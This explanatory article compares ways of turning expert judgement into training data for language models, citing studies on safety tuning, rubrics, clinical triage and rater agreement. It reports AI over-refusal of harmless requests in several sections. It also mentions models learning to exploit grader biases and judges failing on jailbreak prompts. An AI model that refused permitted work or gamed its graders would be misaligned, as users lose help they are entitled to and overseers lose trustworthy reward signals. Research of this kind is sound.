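The argument is plausible for a poem or a clear explanation. It applies less well to the man with chest pressure, because an annotator who doesn't know that a heavy arm is a warning sign can't write the right answer or recognise it. Meta's decision worked, but Meta gives no comparison in which the same annotators spent the same hours on each task, so its account doesn't show that a different division of the budget would have worked worse.

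Rankings also provide little guidance when two answers are close. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer, a detail missing from the records in the triage example. Meta's safety reward model picked the preferred answer in 94.3% of the safety pairs that annotators called significantly different. When the difference was negligible or the annotator was unsure, it did so in 55.3% of pairs, barely better than chance. In training, Meta required a larger gap in reward between the two answers when annotators had recorded a stronger preference.

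### Safety data and needless refusals

Meta started its safety training with written answers and switched to rankings after a few thousand of them. By then, the model's safe replies were often more detailed than those the average annotator wrote.

One of the published safety answers shows how written examples can also teach over-refusal. A user asks for a brutal roast with swearing. In the ideal response, the annotator refuses, says vulgar language is never acceptable, and suggests constructive feedback instead. Under OpenAI's later Model Spec, the model should generally write the roast. Supervised fine-tuning would still teach the refusal, because it trains the model to imitate the written answer whether or not that answer is right.

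To see what rankings added, Meta compared two versions of the model, one with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. The prompts raised the safety scores, especially for the worst answers, and left the helpfulness scores about the same. Meta's reward models produced both sets of scores, so the test would miss any fault those models shared. Only 18% of the safety comparisons put a safe answer against an unsafe one. In 47% both answers were safe, and in 35% both were unsafe, like C and D in the triage example. Most of the safety rankings therefore taught the model which of two safe answers, or which of two unsafe answers, was better.

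Meta also trained six models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus anywhere from none to all of about 100,000 safety examples. As the safety data increased, safety scores rose and average helpfulness stayed flat. On ordinary prompts, even the model with all the safety data refused needlessly only about 0.05% of the time. But on 210 harmless prompts chosen for their alarming words, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", false refusals were far more common and increased with the safety data, which the average helpfulness score did not show.

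Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found the same trade-off with much less data. They trained models on 20,000 general instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples. Without safety examples, the model gave an unsafe answer to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions. Adding 500 to 1,000 was enough to make its answers substantially less harmful, with no clear loss on standard tests of ability. With 2,000, or about 9% of the training data, it was overly cautious on more than half of 50 safe prompts from XSTest, a test of harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds, that resemble dangerous ones.

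The models seem to have learned partly from the wording of the prompts. When Bianchi and colleagues phrased the safety examples as questions ("How do I break into a house?"), the trained model was more likely to obey harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). A model that reacts to wording can miss a harmful request in an unfamiliar form and refuse a safe one that contains a word it saw in harmful prompts. Annotators who write refusals should therefore also write answers to harmless prompts that use the same vocabulary.

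Bianchi and colleagues used safety responses written by GPT-3.5, not by experts. The researchers reviewed the responses by hand, and most were refusals. One published example begins with an apology and the phrase "as an AI language model". Later work suggests that stock openings like this one caused much of the damage.

*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates two parts of a safe answer: the statement that the model won't help and the reasons the request is a problem. The experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers with either part or both. The table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that each model then answered.

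| Safety examples | Refusal statement only | Reasons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 71% | 39% |
| 512 | 32% | 75% | 37% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 71% | 36% |

Models trained only on refusal statements became steadily less useful as the data grew, and at 2,048 examples they answered only 16% of the safe prompts. For models trained only on reasons, the amount of data made little difference to usefulness, and these models were nearly as safe. At 1,024 examples, they complied with 3% of the harmful prompts in one test and 1% in another, compared with 1% and none for the models trained on refusal statements. At 256 examples, the gap on the second test was wider, with 6% for reasons and 2% for refusal statements.

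These results confirm the 2023 finding for one style of answer, but they also show that more safety data does not always lead to more over-refusal. The loss described in the previous section may explain why. When hundreds of records open with the same apology, the model is trained on the same few tokens each time, while the reasons differ from prompt to prompt. The model can then learn to apologise whenever a prompt looks roughly like the ones in training. Answer C, with its "I'm sorry, but I can't give medical advice", is the kind of text to keep out of the ideal responses.

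*Think Before Refusal* (2025) reached a similar result by adding written reflection on whether a request is safe. It raised the share of safety examples with such reflection from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points, fine-tuning Llama 2 7B each time. False refusals fell as the share rose, while safety and general ability held steady. A typical test prompt asked how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). An annotator's explanation of why a request is or isn't dangerous apparently helps the model respond to other requests.

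The right amount of safety data also depends on the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than a 70-billion-parameter one to reach comparable safety. Meta had by then added borderline prompts with helpful answers to teach the model what not to refuse. *Think Before Refusal* also found that larger models in the same family gained more from the reflections.

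Released models do not follow such a clear pattern. *FalseReject* (2025) found that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 complied with 56% of its test prompts, while a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model complied with 78%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1 also complied less often than the small model. These models differed in training data as well as size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either, but it shows that over-refusal was still common in leading models two years after the early experiments. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) still describes false refusal as a side effect of safety fine-tuning, which can block more than 95% of unsafe prompts in some tests.

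The experiments on reasons and reflection all changed the written answers. They do not show whether rankings would have reduced needless refusals with fewer resources, for instance by ranking a helpful answer above an unnecessary refusal to the same harmless prompt.

### Tone and variety

There is less experimental evidence about tone. Zhou and colleagues wrote 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, and found in preliminary tests that the consistent format improved the model. For Llama 3, Meta wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals and checked all new safety data against it. This shows that Meta thought written examples could set the tone of a refusal, but it doesn't show how much the examples changed the tone or whether rankings would have worked better.

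*Llama 2* includes some evidence on the related question of whether training on rankings makes answers more alike. The researchers gave successive versions of the model ten creative and ten factual prompts and sampled 25 answers to each at a range of randomness settings. After RLHF, answers to factual prompts became more uniform even at high settings, while answers to creative prompts stayed about as varied as those of the fine-tuned model. So the loss of variety that some theory predicts need not affect creative and factual answers equally, although twenty prompts are a small sample.

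### Patient messages sorted by one physician

*Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of training on a task similar to the triage example. Savage, a physician, read 2,400 messages from patients at Stanford's outpatient clinics. He used written criteria to decide whether each message was urgent and whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer it. The researchers dropped messages that were ambiguous or needed no response, which left 1,800. They used 1,300 for training, 200 to monitor the training, 100 to choose the best version of each model, and 200 for the final test.

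They started from versions of Llama3 8B and Mistral 7B that the developers had already trained to follow instructions. They fine-tuned each model on Savage's labels and then applied DPO to the best fine-tuned version. The preferred answer in each pair was Savage's label, and the rejected answer was the other label.

The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines two measures. Suppose 40 of the 200 test messages are urgent, and a model marks 50 as urgent, of which 30 really are. Its precision, the share of its urgent labels that are correct, is 30/50, or 0.6. Its recall, the share of urgent messages that it finds, is 30/40, or 0.75. F1 is

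F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.67 here. A perfect model scores 1.

| Decision | Model | Before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should respond | Llama3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Who should respond | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Urgency | Llama3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Urgency | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

Supervised fine-tuning made no statistically significant difference in any of the four rows. DPO then produced large gains in three of them, each with a P value below 0.001, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference between equally good models. In the fourth, Mistral's score for urgency fell slightly, by an amount chance could easily explain.

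The abstract gives Mistral's F1 score for choosing the responder as 0.52 after fine-tuning, but the results section gives 0.58. DPO's gain over the fine-tuned model is therefore either 0.14 or 0.08. The paper reports a P value above 0.99 for the change from the original model's 0.49, which means that the original and fine-tuned models got almost the same number of messages right. That fits 0.52 better, though F1 can change without much change in the number of correct answers.

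F1 also combines missed urgent messages and false alarms into one score, although the difference between them is what matters most in triage. A model that found only 24 of the 40 urgent messages, with 8 false alarms, would score 0.67, the same as the model in the example, but would miss 16 urgent messages instead of 10. Savage and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity, which separate the two errors, in a supplement. The score also depends on how common each label is. If 80% of messages belonged to the category being scored, a program that assigned every message to that category would score 0.89. The untuned Mistral's 0.88 for urgency is therefore hard to judge without knowing how common each label was.

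### Did DPO produce deeper comprehension?

Savage and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning strengthens simple word association, while DPO teaches deeper comprehension by contrasting good and bad answers. They point to a simpler task, spotting urinary tract infections in short case descriptions, where fine-tuning raised Llama3's score from 0.63 to 0.98 and DPO did not improve it further. DPO did help with triage, which has less explicit criteria.

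The rejected answers in the triage data contained no new expert judgement. There were only two possible labels, so when Savage chose "physician" he also rejected "medical assistant", and a short program could produce every rejected answer from the original labels. Fine-tuning on the correct label already lowers the probability of the wrong one. Any gain from DPO therefore came from training differently on the same information.

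DPO's better results may have more ordinary explanations. DPO came after fine-tuning, so the final models had more training in total, and the study has no version that continued fine-tuning for as long instead. The researchers also stopped each run when the validation error levelled off. InstructGPT's ratings kept rising long after a similar measure had levelled off, so the fine-tuned triage models may have been stopped too early. Finally, the researchers tried three values of β, an extra setting in DPO, which gave them up to twelve combinations to choose from, compared with four learning rates for fine-tuning.

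Deeper comprehension should also have helped Mistral recognise urgent messages, but it didn't. The infection task doesn't help decide this, because a score of 0.98 leaves almost no room for any method to improve it.

The results on medical exam questions are better evidence that contrasting correct and wrong answers helps. The researchers turned multiple-choice questions into open ones and used a randomly chosen wrong option as the rejected answer. Exam writers choose wrong options that a candidate might believe, so these pairs contained expert knowledge that the correct answers alone lacked. Fine-tuning raised Llama3's accuracy from 7% to 28%, and DPO then raised it to 36%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 22% to 33% and then to 40%. The extra training could still account for some of the gain from DPO.

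The results of a fourth task, summarising hospital notes, are harder to interpret because GPT-4 both wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results. An older Llama model wrote the rejected summaries. The small gains after DPO (from 4.21 to 4.34 out of 5 for Llama3) could mean that the summaries were better or only that they sounded more like GPT-4.

The study is still useful to a clinic with a modest set of labels. DPO took two to four times as much computing time as fine-tuning, but it needed no more of the physician's time. Before relying on the triage scores, the clinic should put the ambiguous messages back and have a second physician label some of the test messages, because a model trained and tested on one person's decisions may be learning that person's habits. The models only chose labels, so the study doesn't show how DPO would affect the wording of a reply to a frightened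 patient. To test that, physicians would have to compare replies, such as A and B in the chest-pain example.

### Past decisions in an emergency department

A clinic can also use expert decisions without preference training, or without any training at all. In *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models assign emergency patients to one of five levels of urgency. They fine-tuned two small models on past decisions. They also gave GPT-4o, a much larger model, the 40 most similar past cases in its prompt. The table shows the share of patients each method placed at the right level.

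| Method | Korean hospitals | MIMIC hospital records | Handbook cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 52.0% | 56.8% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o with 40 similar cases | 71.8% | 67.8% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 64.9% | 63.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 62.9% | Not tested | 68.9% |

On both sets of hospital records, the small fine-tuned models beat GPT-4o when it received only the question, but lost to it when it was also given similar past cases. Triage practice varies between hospitals and staff often learn it on the job, so even a large model needs to be given the local rules. On the handbook's case studies, which follow published rules and offered few training examples, GPT-4o did better with or without past cases.

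The labels also differed in quality. Experts had reviewed the Korean decisions afterwards and agreed on the correct level. The MIMIC labels were nurses' first assessments, which may include mistakes, so a model can lose points for disagreeing with a wrong label. The Korean test was also demanding because the 689 training patients came from one hospital and the 580 test patients from another.

On the MIMIC records, the similar cases reduced the share of patients whom GPT-4o rated as less urgent than the nurses had from 31.8% to 14.3%, but raised the share it rated as more urgent from 11.4% to 18.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest developing methods that specifically discourage underrating urgency, since it puts patients at greater risk. Their fine-tuning had no preference stage, but a five-level scale would suit one. If the correct level is 2, a physician could judge that level 1 is a tolerable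 mistake and level 4 a dangerous one. Unlike the pairs in the Stanford study, a preference pair that ranked level 1 above level 4 would then contain a judgement that the correct label doesn't.

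## Experiments that change who or what supplies the judgement

In the Stanford study, one physician supplied all the triage labels, and the researchers varied only how the models learned from them. A physician's time is expensive, so developers have also tried getting judgements from general contractors, other models and written rules.

### Rules in place of rankings

Faults in human rankings prompted an experiment at OpenAI. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) report that some annotators who ranked answers to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help users outside the US. They also warn that annotators with incomplete instructions fall back on personal biases, which can make a model overcautious or judgmental in tone. Fixing such faults often means relabelling old data or buying new data.

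The researchers put the rules directly into the reward instead. Their behaviour rules assign each kind of request one of three responses. A request for criminal advice gets a hard refusal, in which the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. A user who wants to harm themselves gets a soft refusal, which acknowledges their emotional state but gives no methods. The model should comply with permitted requests, including borderline ones such as classifying a hateful text.

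The researchers then broke these rules into propositions, statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model estimates the probability that each proposition is true. Mu and colleagues had observed that models judge single propositions more accurately than they rate a whole answer against a long policy. The largest grader's judgements matched the researchers' own labels 93.6% of the time and the smallest grader's only 43.8%, so the method needs a capable model.

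The total reward for an answer is

R = R₀ + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

R₀ is the score from a reward model trained on human rankings of helpfulness. Each φ is a number from the grader, such as the probability that the answer is judgmental, and each w is a weight. To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each safety prompt. For a request that called for refusal, the model wrote one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the forbidden content. The rules determined the correct order, and a program adjusted the weights until the total reward ranked the answers in that order. With about twenty weights, this took a few minutes on a laptop. The researchers labelled just 518 answers by hand, to tune the grader's instructions.

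The experiment compared three versions of a large model. The first was trained without safety data. The second was trained on additional answers and ratings from annotators who had worked under similar instructions for months, and the third was trained with the rule-based reward. Members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. An automatic grader also checked answers to 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

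| Safety training | Safe answers | Permitted requests not refused | Safe answers on WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% |
| Human data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% |
| Rule-based reward | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the first two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rule-based model and 91.7 for the model trained on human data. The rule-based model scored higher because it made far fewer needless refusals. F1 weights the two columns equally, but a developer may care more about one of them. The model trained on human data was the safest in every safety test. On WildChat, it gave unsafe answers 0.2% of the time, compared with 4.0% for the rule-based model. The ratio was about four to one when two other automatic graders were used.

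Those refusals may reflect the choice of answers being compared rather than poor human judgement. The first model trained on the human data refused every permitted request in the test. The annotators had been asked for varied answers, but only a third of the permitted prompts came with a refusal that they had marked down, so the reward model had few examples of a needless refusal losing to a better answer. The researchers replaced one weaker answer to each permitted prompt with a stock refusal and retrained, which produced the 84.7% in the table. This changed the answers being compared but not the annotators' opinions, so better-designed comparisons might have closed more of the gap.

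Rules do make such mistakes quicker to fix. If the model refuses a harmless request during training, the grader penalises that refusal immediately, whereas a gap in human data may go unnoticed until training ends. Adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human safety data also reduced needless refusals by 16%.

People still wrote the rules and ranked answers for helpfulness. Mu and colleagues expect the method to be harder to apply to subjective tasks such as writing a good essay. Its soft refusals were also poor in style until the researchers added more self-harm prompts to the training data. The study compares rules with trained annotators, not clinicians, so it can't show whether experts would have given better guidance on self-harm. OpenAI consulted clinicians for a later mental-health update of ChatGPT.

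### Learning from written principles

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers in light of written principles, and developers fine-tune it on the revised answers. A model then compares pairs of answers under the same principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. Mu and colleagues object that a principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the model to decide what counts as harm.

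OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, teaches the rules themselves to models that reason before they answer. A model generates the training examples, so no one has to write ideal responses. It is given the safety rules in its prompt, writes out its reasoning about a request, citing the relevant rules, and then answers. A second model filters out poor examples. Developers fine-tune on the rest with the rules removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to recall them. During the reinforcement learning that follows, a model with access to the rules judges the answers.

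With both methods, a careless sentence in the rules can affect all of the training data, not only the share of labels that a careless annotator would spoil. But correcting that sentence is much cheaper than hiring annotators again.

The evidence on models as judges is mixed. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites an experiment by Harrison Lee and colleagues in which preferences from an off-the-shelf model worked about as well as human ones for summaries and for helpful, harmless dialogue. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but that model judges tended to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and their own writing. Schwinn and colleagues found that judges of harmfulness could perform close to chance on prompts designed to break a model's safeguards.

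A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman and colleagues tested two judges in commercial use that gave nearly the same verdicts when rerun, yet had a severe bias towards answers in one position. Random mistakes by many annotators partly cancel out over a large dataset, but a bias that recurs in every comparison remains, and reinforcement learning will train the model to exploit it.

### Rubrics as rewards

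Medical answers need more specific criteria than "contains an apology". In *Rubrics as Rewards*, researchers at Scale AI gave each prompt its own rubric and used the resulting scores to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The procedure has five steps.

1. A strong model reads the prompt and a reference answer and writes a list of criteria.
2. It labels each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
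3. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
4. A grader, here GPT-4o-mini, decides whether each answer meets each criterion. The score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.
5. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely.

The last step uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no separate model to predict how well an answer should do. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

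The four answers to the man with chest pressure can serve as a small group. The rubric is invented.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens with the instruction to call 999 | 1.0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tells him not to wait for an antacid to work | 1.0 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Tells him not to drive | 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions aspirin and allergy | 0.3 | Yes | No | No | No |
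| Avoids suggesting that the cause is probably harmless | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Score relative to the group | | +1.59 | 0.00 | −0.48 | −1.11 |

B's score equals the average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. C earns 0.23 only for avoiding D's false reassurance. If the model had produced only answers like C and D, C would score above average and training would make that refusal more common. Preference pairs can also reward a poor answer for being better than a worse one, and a rubric doesn't prevent this when the algorithm compares scores only within a group.

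Partial credit lets a model learn from more groups of answers than a pass-or-fail reward does, because a model learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same score. Bansal and colleagues calculate that when a model succeeds one time in ten, all the answers in a group of eight will fail 43% of the time. In their experiment with search queries, answers received different scores in only 6.5% of groups under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under a graded reward that included the experts' criteria.

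The Scale AI researchers tested the medical version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, which scores answers against rubrics written by physicians. They trained copies of the model on about 3,500 other HealthBench prompts, using different sources of judgement.

| Source of the training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, imitated through supervised fine-tuning | 20.4% |
| A model's overall grade | 23.9% |
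| A model's overall grade, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric runs, the grader read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10. This had worked slightly better overall than adding up fixed weights.

The paper calls the results from the physicians' rubrics and the model's rubrics comparable, though it reports no margin of error for the 1.1-point difference. Reference answers raised the score from model-written rubrics by 3.9 points, so a developer might need an expert to write one good answer per prompt but not the criteria. A stronger model could narrow that 3.9-point gap. In a related test, rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%.

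Training models to imitate expert answers did worst, but this comparison is less fair. HealthBench awards points for many separate items, and training on rubrics rewards a model for covering such items, whereas a physician's short, sensible reply may leave several out. GPT-4o-mini also graded both the training answers and the paper's main results, so a model that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on the test too.

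### Expert-written and model-written rubrics

An average score can hide flaws in individual rubrics, as one of the published rubrics shows. A chemistry question asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, apparently a garbled form of "emulsifiers". The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The model produced seven criteria from this, but only one clearly comes from the reference answer, so the rubric contains little expert knowledge. Another criterion awards points for explaining how immulcifiers work, so an answer that pointed out the mistake could score lower on it than one that treated the word as real.

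*RubricArmor* (2026) describes related faults in rubrics, which make over-optimisation more likely. One model-written rubric for a question about a capital city checked only the capital, so an answer with another factual error still received full marks. A second rubric defined mathematical convergence so loosely that a wrong explanation passed.

*RubricRAG* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones for health questions and research tasks. Without examples, the models wrote rubrics that shared little wording with the human ones and matched their meaning only moderately. The paper concludes that the models missed fine-grained, clinically grounded criteria. But low overlap is weak evidence of poor quality, because two physicians could write different but equally good rubrics.

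Asking experts to rate the rubrics avoids that problem. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts scored rubrics for 60 tasks that AI agents carry out with websites and software tools. On a scale of 1 to 5, expert-designed rubrics averaged 4.6 for relevance and 4.5 for completeness, while generated rubrics averaged 4.3 and 4.1. A generic rubric used for every task scored 1.6 for completeness. The generated rubrics fell short mostly in unusual situations, such as when a website limits how often a program may visit it.

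A clinical rubric might have the same gap, covering common advice but missing a rare drug interaction. *Rubrics as Rewards* offers indirect support for this concern. Removing the model-written pitfalls from its rubrics did not change the HealthBench score, and the researchers suggest that anticipating a model's worst errors takes human intuition and domain expertise.

Developers of methods that generate rubrics automatically still use expert rubrics as the standard. *Rubricon*, from the data company Handshake AI, reports that scores from its generated rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than the best competing method's scores did. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained on a rival's generated rubrics. Neither result shows whether training on the generated rubrics works as well as training on expert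 ones.

### Whether experts still write better answers

Paying physicians to write ideal responses makes less sense if models now write better answers than physicians do. OpenAI's HealthBench already suggested in 2025 that they do. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that answers from GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than physicians' own, although physicians had been able to improve on older models' answers in tests from September 2024. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, and its judgements matched physicians' about as closely as physicians' matched each other's.

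HealthBench Professional (2026) gave physicians better conditions. According to its abstract, as reproduced by the aggregator site Wizwand, specialists in the relevant field answered every task with unlimited time and web access. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
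| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

OpenAI built the test, and The Decoder notes that the benchmark's structure may account for some of the clinical product's lead. However, the choice of tasks worked against OpenAI, which deliberately included more of the conversations that were difficult for its recent models. In about a third of the examples, physicians were trying to make the model fail. GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points over specialists is therefore more impressive than it looks.

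Physicians also wrote the rubrics, with at least three working on each one over three rounds. The average physician's answer earned less than half of the rubric points. This is understandable, because several people revising a list will think of more than one person answering a colleague's question. The scores suggest that physicians are more useful for deciding what a good answer contains than for writing it. They don't show that models can take over the judging, because the physicians' judgement defines a good score.

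An unsafe answer can also score highly. Suppose an answer to the man with chest pressure meets every criterion in the invented rubric except that it tells him to call 111, the line for less urgent problems, instead of 999. It would score 0.74, well above B's 0.41, although B tells him to call 999. A developer who cares about that mistake has to give it a much larger weight or count it separately.

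The same caution applies to answers that people like. For *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public website where licensed therapists reply to users, and generated answers with ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They asked 150 users and 23 therapists to rate the therapists' and models' answers without telling them that any came from a model. Both groups found the models' answers clearer, more respectful and more supportive. Yet 74% of participants said they would prefer help from a human therapist, and therapists hesitated to recommend a model for anything beyond general information, often because it might be wrong or harmful.

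The ratings mostly measure communication, not whether the advice was correct or whether anyone felt better after following it. The researchers had checked beforehand that no answer in the survey was harmful, so the study couldn't measure how often models give dangerous advice. The therapists' replies were also existing posts on a message board, and therapists might take more care if they knew their replies would train a model. The study gives developers good reason to let models draft the wording of supportive replies, but little reason to let them decide what is safe to say.

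Models can also underrate expert writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), a model wrote rubrics for judging how a research paper should continue, and the first versions scored model-written text 4.2 points above the experts'. The researchers then repeatedly showed a second model where the rubrics had failed and asked it to improve them. By the fifth revision, the experts' text scored 2.76 points higher than the model-written text on papers that hadn't been used to revise the rubrics.

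The experts' published writing provided the standard in that experiment, though the experts graded nothing. The researchers assumed that the human text was better and searched for criteria that favoured it, so its final lead can't prove that it was better. The rubrics also mistakenly rewarded a "mini-paper" inside every section.

### Safety data from templates and recorded rules

Safety training needs harmful prompts in many languages, but native speakers willing to write them are scarce, and models often refuse even to translate them. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, avoid these problems by removing the dangerous words before translation. For instance, a model replaces the name of a drug with a slot marked "illicit substance" and translates the harmless sentence that remains. It then fills the slot with harmful items, harmless ones or names from the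 local culture. Other models check the results.

This method produced about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages from 2,500 English ones. A harmless version can differ from a harmful one by a single phrase, and such contrasts teach a model not to react to wording alone. The researchers report that training on the data made models more resistant to attacks in several languages and reduced over-refusal.

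In the human check, safety experts who spoke the languages made 600 judgements. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. Some prompts labelled harmless still read as dangerous, or could be dangerous in certain circumstances, even though the automatic checks had approved them. A developer who used the labels unchecked would count some sensible refusals as errors and might train the model to stop making them.

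Lyu and Rahmani addressed a different problem. When a model judges two answers, it usually leaves no record of how it reached its verdict. In their method, a model only fills in a form, recording the topic of the request, whether the user wants step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal, among other things. Eight written rules turn each form into a verdict. For example, if an answer refuses a request for instructions on a sensitive topic, the refusal is justified. A fixed order of verdicts then decides which answer is preferred. Anyone can later recompute the label from the form without running the model again.

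A reproducible label can still be wrong, because the rules will produce a bad label if the model misreads the request. The form also doesn't distinguish dangerous instructions from a safe alternative. If a user asks for a dangerous method and the answer explains a safe one instead, the rules could label the answer "harmful compliance", the worst verdict, even though OpenAI's safe completions are meant to be that kind of answer. However, an auditor can see which rule caused the error, which is much harder when a model gives a single overall verdict.

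The form-filling model produced valid output for 192 of 200 test prompts. All eight failures occurred on harmful prompts about self-harm, so dropping them would remove examples where the model most needs guidance. After training on 465 preference pairs, a model refused 85% of toxic prompts, but also 41% of harmless prompts that resembled unsafe ones. Lyu and Rahmani stress that these rates measure refusals, not whether the other answers were safe.

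### Why a Polish project kept human annotators

The developers of PLLuM, a family of Polish language models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs, limited their use of existing models to generate training data, though these could have produced most of it. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (Pęzik, Żarnecki and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Many licences restrict the use of a model's output to build another model. Teams that never learn to write their own data may stay dependent on foreign systems. A model trained on another model's output can also inherit its biases, which could conflict with the project's own definition of neutrality, and repeating this process can degrade quality.

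Their most concrete reason is language. In a formal Polish email, the first line after the greeting begins with a lower-case letter, and no comma follows the closing phrase. A GPT-4-style email broke both conventions and opened with a literal translation of "I hope this message finds you in good health", which sounds wrong in Polish. Fewer than 100 well-written emails were enough to teach PLLuM the correct conventions. People wrote or adapted 49% of the examples used for supervised fine-tuning, models generated 7%, and the rest came from existing language datasets converted with templates.

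For the PLLuM models' preference training, more than 50 annotators made over 40,000 judgements, many about safety. They rated answers, ranked sets of four, or chose the best reply during a conversation. Across four models, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer fell from 71–79% to about 1%. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from roughly 1% or less to 3–9%, so using human judgement did not prevent the usual trade-off. The project also used up to 5,000 preferences built from models' answers to questions about government documents. Pęzik and colleagues don't compare the effects of the human and model-made preferences, so we can't tell from the results whether the human judgements improved safety enough to justify their extra cost.

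Ranking also brought back some of the English punctuation that the written examples had removed. The annotators were ranking answers from models trained mostly on English, and if all four answers follow English conventions, the best one does too. Annotators could write their own answer in Polish when none of the four met the criteria, which takes longer but puts correct Polish into the data.

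## Whether experts agree with one another

A developer who pays a physician to judge answers usually assumes that other competent physicians would choose the same labels. The Stanford study relied on this assumption because all its triage labels came from one physician. Researchers can test the assumption by having several experts judge the same answers.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, ran such a test in mental health. They wrote messages from imaginary users, covering risks such as suicidal thoughts, hallucinations and continued drug use, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together reviewing the rating scales, rating practice examples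 and discussing their differences. They then rated all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each one.

The researchers measured agreement mainly with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which splits the variation in ratings into parts. For a single rater,

ICC = V(answers) / [V(answers) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V(answers) is the variance due to real differences between answers, V(raters) is the variance due to some raters being more generous than others, and V(rest) is the remaining variance. An ICC of 1 means a rating depends only on the answer. The researchers followed a convention that treats an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent.

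They also used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement observed with the disagreement expected if someone dealt out the same ratings at random:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would predict. A negative value means they disagreed more than chance would predict. Krippendorff advises against relying on data with an alpha below 0.67.

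| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha | Rater A's mean | Rater B's mean | Rater C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
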